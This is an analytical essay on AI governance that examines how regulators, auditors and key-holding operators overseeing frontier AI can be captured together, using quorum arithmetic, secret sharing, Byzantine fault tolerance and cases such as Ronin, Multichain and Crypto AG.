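# When Separate AI Operators Are Not Independent: Political Consolidation, Coordinated Capture and the Limits of Operator Diversity

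## What operators do and why their independence matters

Several governments have begun to build systems for checking the most powerful AI models, and these systems need operators. An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system, or a system that checks or controls AI, and that can change, stop or refuse its use. Examples include the company behind a chatbot, a public office that registers AI developers, and a firm that audits them. The power to refuse matters most in this definition, so a contractor that hosts a regulator's database and must carry out the regulator's every instruction is not an operator.

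Some safeguards divide a decision among several operators. If a single office can approve a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), whoever gains control of that office can approve any run. If several organisations share the decision and most of them must agree, gaining control of one achieves little. This works only while the organisations are actually independent, because seven offices that all answer to one minister provide no more protection than one office.

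### Four kinds of governance infrastructure

Debates about AI law mostly concern what the rules should require. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that these debates neglect the institutions and processes that create and implement rules. Governance infrastructure consists of the parts of this system that enforcement depends on: registries, audits, monitoring of computing power, and approval keys. Each gives a different power to whoever controls it.

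On 10 November 2026, New York State opened a portal where the largest AI developers must register before 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the registry. Under the statute, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no such company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, five percent or more of it. DIGIT publishes the list of companies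 that have filed.

How useful a registry is to an attacker depends on the consequences of not being registered. A developer that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties under the law, so someone who controlled the state's list could harass a developer with fines and legal costs. Hadfield proposes a stronger national registry, under which commercial buyers would also have to verify that a model is registered, perhaps each time their software calls on it. Suspending a registration would then quickly halt the model's use, which Hadfield calls an off-switch. Someone who controlled this registry could therefore take a model off the market.

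In an audit, an outsider examines whether a developer does what the law or its own published promises require. Illinois will require independent safety audits under SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they handle severe risks. An auditor has power because other people rely on its verdict without repeating the work. If someone captures the auditor, audits appear to continue as normal while unsafe systems receive good reports. In New York, the centre belongs to a state university and the registry to a state department, but an outsider cannot tell from those affiliations whether one would resist pressure if the other gave in.

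Computing power can be monitored because large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power, so that they can bill for them. Researchers have trained software on such signals to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Tracking where chips are by timing the signals they return needs some further engineering. Ansari also found that regulation in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means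 of checking them. For now, cloud companies are the operators best placed to monitor, because they hold the records and can cut a customer off.

An approval key is a cryptographic secret without which an action does not take effect. Ansari found no prototype of a scheme in which several parties or governments must sign before an AI training run can start, and rates such schemes as speculative. A working example exists in the internet's domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses. One key at the top of the directory lets computers check that its entries are genuine. Under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the body that looks after the top of the directory, the hardware that holds this key works only when three of seven appointed officers take part. Seven other people each hold a share of a second secret that protects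 the backup copies, and five of them are needed to rebuild that secret. All must come from "organizationally separate parties" with no affiliation to three named organisations: PTI, which manages the key, ICANN, which contracts it to do so, and Verisign. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the seven share holders come from six countries.

The machines are less widely spread than the officers. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) assigned the first officers to one facility on the East Coast of the United States and one on the West Coast, and the current list still sorts them into East and West. The IANA policy also requires that everything needed to activate the hardware stay inside the facility, where the officers have keys to safe deposit boxes. On the face of the policy, then, the main obstacles for a government that seized the building would be locked boxes and alarms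 rather than the need for foreigners' consent. Spreading the officers over many countries protects well against a conspiracy among them, but less well against the state where the machines are located.

### Capture, accident and lobbying

Capture means gaining enough control over an operator to make it act, or refuse to act, against its stated purpose. An attacker may buy the operator, threaten its director, appoint a loyal successor or break into its computers. In coordinated capture, one attacker captures several operators, at once or in a planned sequence.

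Hadfield's proposal for regulating AI, meant partly to reduce capture, also shows how coordinated capture could happen. She would have the government license several competing private regulators, which would set technical requirements for AI developers and check that the developers meet them. A private regulator that took bribes or failed to meet the government's goals would lose its licence, and with it all its customers. She therefore thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public agencies, and perhaps less likely. Her argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, but it seems reasonable for capture by industry. However, she also writes that the scheme's integrity depends entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the regulators well. A government that wanted bad decisions could threaten every regulator's licence at the same time, even if the regulators competed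 with one another and had different owners.

Accidents can also disable operators, sometimes several at once. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for unavailable officers or facilities, a lost key and a compromised key. The distinction is sound because precautions against loss do not work well against capture. Unlike a flood, an attacker chooses which operators to target, starting with the weakest of those whose votes are still missing and stopping once there are enough. The staff of a flooded office also report the flood and want to reopen, whereas a captured office keeps reporting that all is well. Adding offices within one ministry helps against floods but hardly at all against someone who controls that ministry.

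Ordinary lobbying leaves the operator able to say no. A company that argues its case before a regulator, pays for studies or campaigns for a softer law is trying to change the regulator's mind or the rule itself. In practice, the operator was free if the lobbyist accepts a refusal, but probably not if the director then loses her post or the agency loses its budget.

The border is not sharp, though. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator puts an industry's interest ahead of the public's. The causes Hadfield lists include bribery, campaign finance, the movement of staff between government and industry, overload and lack of expertise. Much of this is legal, and none of it requires anyone to give an order. An agency that knows only what developers choose to disclose about their AI models may make wrong decisions in good faith. That dependence becomes capture when a developer can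 use it to decide the outcome against the agency's purpose. Until then, it is a weakness that a more determined attacker would look for.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to force a false approval, block a proper one, or read secret information. These aims require different amounts of control, and defending against one can make another easier to achieve.

To force a false approval, an attacker needs as many operators as the rules require for a valid decision, and each of them must sign an approval it should have refused. This is difficult and leaves a record, but the record helps only if someone reads it in time. Once the developer has trained the model and passed it to others, an authority can still withdraw the certificate but cannot recall the model.

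Where the rules require broad agreement, blocking a decision takes fewer accomplices than forcing one through, because they only need to keep approvals below the required number. Blocking is also easier to excuse, because a captured office that asks for one more study looks much like a careful one. The victim may be a competitor whose product never gets its permit. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registries. Blocking is not always the milder danger, because where operators must agree before anyone can switch off a harmful system, whoever blocks the decision keeps the system running.

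An attacker who only wants to read confidential files needs the least control over operators. Access to one operator that holds the full file is enough, and the attacker can leave that operator's decisions alone, so nothing in its conduct looks odd. Infobae reports that from 2027 the largest developers must send New York's DIGIT office a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their own models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel through which states could share confidential safety reports. This would let more regulators check the same claims, but it would also create more places from which the claims could leak. The IANA policy deals with this danger by splitting the secret so that no person or organisation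 ever holds all of it. A safety report is harder to split, because the people who check it have to understand the whole.

### The idea of operator diversity

The case for using several operators is simple. An actor who must take over several unconnected organisations needs more time, more money and more accomplices than an actor who needs only one, and is more likely to be seen, since every approach is a chance for somebody to refuse and talk. "Unconnected" is the condition on which all of this depends. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, state a similar condition for layers of safeguards around groups of interacting AI systems: the layers together are robust if their ways of failing are largely uncorrelated. They write about market rules, monitoring and regulation, not about organisations that vote, and they state the condition without testing it. It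 applies to organisations all the same. If one law, one owner or one election can move five operators, the attacker pays once and gets five. (Whether several competing AI projects are safer than a single one is a different dispute, about who builds AI and not about who checks it.)

### Seven operators

In a hypothetical example, seven operators check reports on large AI training runs. Before starting a run, a developer submits a report describing the computing power and data it will use and the safety tests it plans. Each operator studies the report and decides for itself, and any five of the seven can approve the run. Country A has three of the operators: a company, a public agency and a university. Country B has two, a company and an agency. Country C has one, and the seventh is an international body.

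No such group exists. IANA's policy also requires five of seven share holders to rebuild its backup secret, but the seven operators have to exercise judgement rather than guard a secret. An operator that does not answer counts as not approving the run.

No country has five of the seven operators, so none can approve a run alone, although the three in country A can stop any run by withholding their approval together. But the list of members omits most of what an attacker would want to know. The company in country A may earn half its income from contracts with the agency there, and a minister may appoint the head of the university. The two companies, in different countries, may have the same largest shareholder. The international body may depend on funding that one government can withdraw. Even if none of this is true today, a merger or an election could make it true next year without changing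 the list. For any such group, it therefore matters both whether the operators are independent now and whether they will stay independent.

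## How many operators an attacker must capture

The five-of-seven rule in the example is a quorum rule, which sets how many operators must agree before an action takes effect. Such a rule is usually written k-of-n, where n is the number of operators and k is the number that must agree. An attacker needs k operators to force an approval and n − k + 1 to block one, because blocking requires leaving fewer than k operators that could approve. Under five-of-seven, the attacker needs five operators to force an approval and three to block one.

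These two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is eight here. If the rule required six approvals, an attacker would need six operators to force an action and two to block one. If it required all seven, any single operator could block. So with a fixed membership, making abuse harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Only a larger group can raise both numbers. Under a 15-of-21 rule, forcing takes fifteen operators and blocking takes seven.

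Outages also reduce the number of operators an attacker must capture to block a decision. In the example, silence counts as refusal, so if two operators are offline, the attacker needs only one more. Designers who worry about outages therefore tend to choose a low k. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network built by the games company Sky Mavis, allowed withdrawals once five of its nine validators (the computers that confirm transactions) had signed. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose five because some validators kept falling behind. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis then raised the requirement to eight of nine, Fortune (2022) reported. This made theft harder, but it also meant that two unresponsive validators could block every withdrawal.

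### Splitting a secret

A quorum set by statute holds only as long as people obey the statute, but cryptography can partly enforce a quorum for using an approval key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

The method rests on a fact from school geometry. Two points fix a straight line, but one point leaves infinitely many lines possible. More generally, k points fix one curve of degree k − 1. For five-of-seven, someone draws a random curve of degree four that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each operator one other point on it. Five operators can calculate the curve and read off the secret. Four cannot even narrow it down, because for every possible secret there is exactly one curve through their four points, and all these curves are equally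 likely. (Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes "equally likely" exact.)

A five-of-seven scheme withstands the theft of four pieces and the loss of two. For storing keys, Shamir favoured n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of pieces and k is the number needed to recover the key. With seven pieces, this gives a four-of-seven scheme, which withstands the theft of three or the loss of three.

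An attacker might steal the pieces of a secret slowly, perhaps one a year. Shamir's defence is to reissue the pieces periodically, using a new curve for the same secret, so that old and new pieces cannot be combined. This works well against theft but does little about a captured director, who receives the new piece along with everyone else. Shamir also described a company in which any three pieces can sign a cheque and the president holds three. The number of pieces required therefore overstates the number of people a forger must capture, since the president alone is enough.

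### Captured operators that lie

Captured operators can hand over what they hold, and they can also tell some colleagues that they approve and others that they refuse. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), using a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If the generals send only messages that nobody can later prove they sent, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members. Unforgeable signed messages remove this limit in the paper's setting, where a general can also tell when a message has failed to arrive.

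On a real network, a slow machine looks the same as a silent one. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a working system for such networks, where a group of n members needs n ≥ 3f + 1 to tolerate f captured members, even with signatures. The group must be able to decide after n − f answers, because the f captured members may never reply. But the missing members may be honest and merely slow, and f of the answers may come from captured members. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f captured ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

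With seven operators, f is two and the group needs five answers to decide, as in the example. An attacker who captures a third operator can block decisions and also get two incompatible ones approved. Any two groups of five drawn from seven share at least three members. If the attacker holds those three, they can sign both decisions, each with a different pair of honest operators who have heard of only that one. Two developers could then each hold a valid approval for the same reserved computing power, unless someone trustworthy compares the approvals.

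Both theories assume a limit on how many parties fail together. Shamir assumes that fewer than k pieces are exposed, and Castro and Liskov assume that at most f machines are faulty. Neither explains why the limit would hold in practice. Castro and Liskov assume "independent node failures", and write that under attack this requires different software, a different master password and a different administrator for each machine. Their guarantee allows for an adversary who coordinates the machines it has captured, but it does not cover a shared weakness that lets the adversary capture too many of them. Seven directors whom one minister can replace share such a weakness, and better cryptography would not remove it.

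### One event that captures all seven

Suppose that over some period an attacker captures each of the seven operators with probability 0.1, and that each capture is independent of the others. Forcing an approval requires at least five captures. There are 21 ways to pick five operators out of seven, so the probability of exactly five captures is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², or about 0.017%. Including the cases of six and seven captures raises the probability of a forced approval to about 0.018%, or roughly one in 5,700. A block requires at least three captures, which has a probability of about 2.6%.

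Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. An example is a law that puts all seven operators under one minister. Each operator's total risk stays at 0.1, so its risk from all other causes falls to about 0.082. Examining the operators one at a time would not reveal the change. Yet the probability of a forced approval rises more than a hundredfold, to about 2.0%. The probability of a block rises only from 2.6% to 3.5%, because three separate captures were never very unlikely.

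| Rule | Forced approval, independent captures | Forced approval, with the common event | Block, independent captures | Block, with the common event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 15-of-21 | about 3 in 100 billion | 2.0% | 0.33% | 2.1% |

If captures were independent, tripling the group would make a forced approval practically impossible. But when a single event can capture every member, the larger group is no safer than the smaller one, because the 2% chance of that event does not fall as members are added.

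The 2% is an invented figure. Reliability engineers call the share of a part's failures that comes from common causes the beta factor, which is 20% in the example. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite an industrial safety standard that expects roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of deliberately different design. At 5%, the probability of a forced approval in the seven-operator example would be about 0.51%, 29 times the figure for independent operators. At 0.5%, it would be 0.067%, about four times that figure. Engineers get these low beta factors by designing systems to be different and checking that they are. Organisations subject to the same laws and competing for the same funding will probably have higher ones.

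Limiting how many members one event can capture helps much more than adding members. An event that captures five of the seven is as bad as one that captures all seven. If the event captures only four, the attacker still has to win over one of the other three, and the risk of a forced approval drops from 2.0% to about 0.55%. If it captures only three, the risk is about 0.12%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander prove a related result for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If every auditor shares components with the system under audit, adding auditors cannot reduce the chance of missing a fault below the chance that a shared component makes them all miss it. A single auditor without those components can do better than any number of auditors with them. Their model concerns missed faults rather than captured organisations, and its parameters are assumptions, but the lower limit is calculated in the same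 way.

### The effective number of operators

The effective number of operators summarizes the protection that seven correlated operators give as the number of fully independent operators that would give the same protection. The usual formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers.

To derive it, score each operator 1 if captured and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of capture. One score has variance p(1 − p), a measure of how much it fluctuates. The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, so a larger group has a steadier average. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each pair adds to the fluctuation, and the variance of the average becomes

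p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Setting this equal to p(1 − p)/n_eff, the variance for n_eff independent operators, and solving gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ measures how strongly the capture of one operator is correlated with the capture of another. If ρ is 0, learning that one operator has been captured doesn't change the probability that the others have been, and if ρ is 1, either all of them are captured or none are. The common event in the example produces a ρ of about 0.18, so if one operator has been captured, the chance that any particular other has been captured too is 27% instead of 10%. The seven operators are then equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

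At ρ = 0.5, seven operators count as 1.75 independent ones, and twenty-one count as 1.91. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of operators counts as more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found a similar pattern for sources with correlated errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Similar correlations occur in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a ρ of about 0.44 for a panel of nine AI judges that other researchers had found to be equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

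One weakness of the formula for judging capture is that it assumes every pair of operators is equally correlated, whereas two agencies of one government are presumably tied more closely than either is to a foreign company. Suppose that the three operators in country A always fall together and the other four are fully independent. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.14, which gives an effective number of 3.8, even though a single capture in country A now blocks every decision. The probability of a block has risen from 2.6% to about 10%.

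The formula also describes the variance of an average, not the chance that many operators fall at once. With the common event, going from seven operators to twenty-one raises the effective number from 3.3 to 4.5, but the risk of a forced approval stays at 2.0%. Correlations between pairs do not determine that risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider nine reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two. If the shared misses come from one common flaw, all nine miss the same fault 4.64% of the time. If faults instead vary gradually in difficulty, the figure could be 0.94% with the same pairwise data. Telling these cases apart requires data on three or more reviewers at once. The effective number therefore shows that seven correlated operators offer less protection than seven independent ones, but it is a poor estimate of how safe they are.

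### An attacker who chooses

These calculations all assume that capture happens at a certain rate, which suits accidents better than an attacker who picks the targets. The average risk per operator is a poor guide to how hard it would be to capture the five most vulnerable operators. If one ministry pays the salaries at five operators, an attacker needs to capture only the ministry to control all five.

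Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same distinction in their model of audits. When a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor relies on logs that the AI provider could alter, the audit catches an average of 46.5% of faults across four kinds. It catches none of the faults of two kinds, and an adversary free to choose would use one of those. The average depends on assumed values, but the zeros do not, because an auditor cannot find faults that have been removed from the records.

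Against a strategic opponent, it makes more sense to count how many separate controllers an attacker must capture to decide the outcome. The smallest number that is enough is the minimum capture number. A controller is the person or body that can actually decide what an operator does, regardless of who owns the operator on paper. Every quorum has two minimum capture numbers, one for forcing a decision and one for blocking it.

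In the example, if each listed operator decides independently, an attacker must capture five to force an approval and three to block one. Suppose instead that the government of country A can in practice decide for its three operators and the government of country B for its two. The attacker can then force any approval by capturing both governments, or block any approval by capturing only country A's, although the membership list still has seven organisations and the rule still requires five approvals.

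Ronin's loss shows the same gap in practice, with a quorum of five signatures but a minimum capture number of one. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators and could still obtain a signature from a fifth, run by a separate organisation called Axie DAO. Axie DAO had given Sky Mavis this access in November 2021 to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker got in by compromising one Sky Mavis employee, and the company noticed only six days later.

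In one of its updates, Ronin gave the small number of validators as the root cause, and the company planned to have more than a hundred eventually. From the details, concentrated control seems to have mattered at least as much. If the nine validators had been managed separately, an attacker would have needed five intrusions. Increasing the number to a hundred would not help if one company could sign for most of them. A correlation estimated from past failures would probably not have revealed the danger either, because the fifth signature depended on a forgotten permission that had never caused trouble. To find it, somebody would have had to list who could sign for whom.

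The minimum capture number resembles the "Nakamoto coefficient", a measure of cryptocurrency decentralization that Srinivasan and Lee proposed in *Quantifying Decentralization* in 2017. They divide a system into its essential parts, such as the computers that confirm transactions, the software those computers run and the exchanges where people trade. For each part, they count the fewest entities that together hold 51% of it, and the lowest count is the system's score. Using the lowest count rather than the average makes sense because an attacker needs to capture only one part.

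Srinivasan and Lee leave open which parts of a system are essential, and their results show how much the score depends on what the analyst counts. Bitcoin scored one because most users ran the same program. An analyst who considered that harmless could leave the program out and get a higher score. If the analyst then counted countries instead of mining companies, the score would be one again, since a crackdown by the Chinese government would have hit more than half of all mining. A minimum capture number has the same weakness because it depends on an accurate list of controllers, and a change of government can make that list out of date overnight.

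The number also does not measure how hard each operator is to capture. Three badly funded operators may be easier to capture than one well-defended one, so an attack that requires capturing more operators is not necessarily harder.

Emergency rules can also reduce the number of operators an attacker must capture. Using the internet's top-level key normally requires three of its seven officers. If the officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's recovery procedure lets the organisation that manages the key drill open the safe deposit boxes and sign without them. Its staff must film and attest to the event, which makes secret misuse harder, but they don't need anyone else's consent. An attacker would therefore need to capture only that organisation, provided it could credibly claim that the officers were unavailable.

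## How to tell separate names from separate control

A quorum's membership list shows only nominal independence, which means that the members are separate in name, legal form or address. Protection comes from effective independence, which is an operator's ability to refuse an order that other operators obey and to bear the consequences. No register records that ability, so an investigator counting the controllers behind a quorum has to infer it from company filings, contracts, budgets and login records.

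### Four tests and what they miss

The easiest thing to check is whether two operators are separate legal persons, meaning that each can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. This test detects when a ministry has listed three of its departments as three operators. It detects little else, because one person can usually set up any number of companies.

Comparing owners shows when two companies have the same parent, but it misses owners who conceal their stakes and influence that comes through loans or large contracts. It also can't be used for operators without shareholders. In the seven-operator example, both public agencies and the international body have no shareholders, and a university usually has none either.

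An investigator can look at who makes an operator's decisions: who appoints and dismisses its directors, who approves its budget, and who can overrule its verdicts. This would reveal a minister who picks the head of a university. But it misses anyone who can act without a formal decision, such as a system administrator who could sign an approval the board has never seen.

To identify the administrator, the investigator has to examine who holds the passwords, servers and keys day to day, and who could lock the others out. This doesn't show who has power over the person with the password. She may be the only one able to sign, but someone else may be able to fire her. Operators that rent from the same cloud company raise a further problem, which belongs under shared technology.

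Failing any of these tests is strong evidence of common control, because an attacker needs only one route. Passing one is weak evidence of independence, since the attacker could be using a route that the test doesn't cover.

### Multichain's shared key

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that locks a customer's cryptocurrency on one network and issues an equivalent on another. Several servers each held a share of the key to the locked funds and had to sign together, which serves the same purpose as Shamir's scheme. A customer, Fantom Foundation, later claimed that Multichain's terms described these servers as "incapable of one-person control". The High Court of Singapore recorded this claim in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), when it assessed damages after a default judgment. Multichain did not take part, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account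 and made no finding on its merits.

However, Multichain's own statement supports the central point. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the servers ran in the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police detained him on 21 May 2023 and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. According to DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*, the team found that its server access keys no longer worked. It could not complete an upgrade, and customers complained that their money was not arriving.

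Zhaojun's family got into the account with information from his home computer and let the engineers make limited repairs. On 7 July somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. His sister found a login from Kunming, China, and transferred another $220 million to wallets she controlled. The team said she did this to protect the money. The police then detained her too. Multichain closed a week after the theft. It could not even take down its own website, and it did not say who had taken the money.

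The minimum capture number was therefore one, both for forcing a transfer and for blocking the service. Anyone logged in to the account could potentially reach all the servers, and the arrest of one man stopped the repairs, whether or not the police were interested in the bridge. Splitting the key protected against the theft of a single server, but all the servers had the same administrator. Comparing company names would not have revealed common control either, since the two Multichain companies that Fantom sued apparently had the same director and shareholder. Mikko Ohtamaa, a security researcher, told DL News that an audit could easily have found the single account, and that audits should cover the legal entities behind the keys as well as the code.

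### Ronin's fifth signature

The Ronin theft is harder to classify because the fifth signature came from a separate organisation, Axie DAO. Ronin counts five compromised keys in both of its accounts of the theft, but describes the fifth differently from Sky Mavis's four. The attacker obtained Axie DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems, through a server that let players make transactions without paying fees.

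If that description is right, the attacker may never have held Axie DAO's key. An inspector who asked only where each key was stored could then have found five keys in two organisations and concluded that the two had separate control.

Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone at Axie DAO saw the withdrawals before its validator signed them. Axie DAO had the formal right to refuse, but it couldn't use that right without knowing about the requests. Ronin later admitted that Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis learned of the theft only when a user failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. An operator is therefore independent in practice only if it has some warning before its signature takes effect, as well as the right to withhold it.

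### Crypto AG's hidden owners

Someone with access to the systems at Multichain and Ronin could have found the problem, but the police tried and failed to find out who controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The fullest official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services.

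In 1970 the CIA and its German counterpart, the BND, secretly became joint owners of Crypto AG. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes an agreement they signed in Munich that year. The company exported some machines with "weak" encryption, which the agencies could break with realistic effort. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive in Washington, says more than 100 countries bought rigged devices. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993.

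In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police who owned it and that it deliberately weakened machines for export. Army specialists did not get a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out the charge.

The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had held a Crypto AG sales engineer for nine months and the press had reported his story. They questioned him and twenty current and former employees, directors and advisers, of whom only two could describe any manipulation. They traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. In 1995 the police concluded that they could not establish the true owners, and in 1997 they gave Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising the inconclusive inquiry.

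Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but it told the police that it had no indication of this. It also used what it knew about the weak machines to decrypt foreign messages itself. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, no defence minister learned of the operation before 2019.

Crypto AG was a separate legal entity with its own board, and its staff ran the business day to day. Only some of the managers knew who owned it, so most employees could have denied foreign control in good faith. The Swiss authorities protected themselves by examining the machines they bought, and the committee believes that Crypto AG never sold them weak ones. Checking an operator's work can give some protection even when nobody can identify its owner.

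Using a second supplier might not have helped the foreign customers. SecurityWeek reported on an investigation by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which found that a smaller Swiss company, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated equipment as part of a similar scheme. If SRF is right, a government that bought from both companies to spread its risk may have been relying on suppliers with the same hidden controller.

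### Could the operator refuse and survive?

The four tests cover the usual routes of control. A counterfactual test checks the result itself: whether this operator could refuse an order that the others obey, and survive. An investigator picks a specific order and a specific person who might give it, then works out what would happen if the operator refused. Someone might dismiss the director, stop the funding, withdraw a licence or change a password. The investigator estimates how long each step would take and whether the operator could still vote in the meantime.

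An operator that can refuse only when others do gives little protection once the others have given in. If all seven operators refuse together, a hostile government has to punish or replace several of them at once, but a lone refuser is much easier to isolate.

Nobody can observe a refusal that has not happened, but there is indirect evidence in past refusals and their consequences, in the rules on dismissal, and in how many months an operator could pay its staff without its main funder. Operators can also run part of the test as a drill. Multichain's engineers would have discovered their dependence on Zhaojun's account before the police did if they had tried to run the servers without it for one day.

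The test also doesn't give a simple yes or no. Almost any organisation will yield to enough force, and an agency may be able to defy an investor but not a finance minister. Anyone reporting a result therefore has to say who is applying the pressure and what the organisation would lose by refusing, for example that the university could refuse the education ministry even if it lost a year's grant. This makes the test awkward to use in a rule that needs a clear threshold. But a clear answer about legal personality would be less useful, because it leaves out most of the ways to apply pressure.

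Hidden control is the more serious difficulty, because an investigator who doesn't know about the CIA's stake in Crypto AG can't ask whether the CIA gave an order. An investigator who asked who could replace the company's board would still have found the foundation in Liechtenstein. The police needed evidence of a crime to go further. A body that selects operators can be stricter and reject any candidate whose controller it can't identify.

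### How courts look behind company names

Competition lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because laws against collusion apply only when there are at least two separate parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a jury had found that a steel company conspired with its wholly owned subsidiary to keep a newcomer out of the market for steel tubing. The US Supreme Court held that the two could not conspire because they had a single set of interests. It did not matter how closely the parent supervised the subsidiary, because the parent could take full control whenever the subsidiary acted against its wishes. This reasoning is close to the counterfactual test, which depends on what would happen after a disagreement.

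In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to exercise "decisive influence" over it unless the parent proves otherwise. The European Commission had fined the chemicals group Akzo Nobel for a cartel in which its subsidiaries took part, and the parent argued that the subsidiaries ran their own commercial policy.

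The company gained by being treated as one unit in the American case but would have gained by being treated as several in the European case, so companies can be expected to describe their independence in whichever way suits them. The European presumption seems the better model for a group of AI operators. Operators with one owner would count as one until they proved that they could act independently, which puts the burden of proof on those who have the documents.

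A company can control another without owning all of it. Under the EU's 2004 merger regulation, control means being able to exercise decisive influence, through shares, contracts or any other means. A shareholder with 40% may have control if the others rarely turn up to vote. A shareholder that can veto the budget or the choice of senior managers may also have it, even if it can only block these decisions and not force them.

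Beneficial-ownership rules are meant to identify the people behind a chain of companies. In Britain, a company must register anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. New York's 5% threshold for AI developers would reveal many more names. Such registers depend on honest filing. Five allies who each hold 20% of a British company can stay off its register if they conceal their agreement. The US Treasury exempted domestic companies from its ownership register in March 2025.

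### Why a test made for markets can miss political control

Competition authorities look at who decides on prices, investment and commercial strategy. A state-owned AI company may decide all of these itself, compete hard with another state-owned company, and still obey an order from the president's office once a year. EU merger rules allow state companies to be counted separately if each has an independent power of decision. The European Commission sometimes combines them. In 2016, when it examined a venture between the French utility EDF and the Chinese nuclear company CGN, it treated China's state energy companies as a group, but it was still looking at their commercial conduct.

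Most public operators fall outside the analysis. European competition law covers organisations that carry on an economic activity. In 1994 the Court of Justice held that Eurocontrol, an international body for air traffic safety, was not doing so when it performed its public tasks. The agencies and the international body in the seven-operator example would probably be excluded for the same reason.

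Merger control also looks for a lasting change of control. An attacker who wants one dangerous training run approved may need to control five operators only for an afternoon. A minister can do that without owning anything, through appointments, budgets or the threat of prosecution, and it can be easier still when one party controls several public bodies. A finding under competition law that two operators are separate companies is therefore useful evidence about their owners, but weak evidence about whether a government could control both.

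### Shared investors, shared funders and honest agreement

Several large technology companies have invested in competing AI developers. In October 2025 Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, which later share sales will have diluted. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon, which had already put $8 billion into Anthropic, committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, alongside $30 billion from Nvidia. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings that the New York Times obtained, but had no voting rights or board seats.

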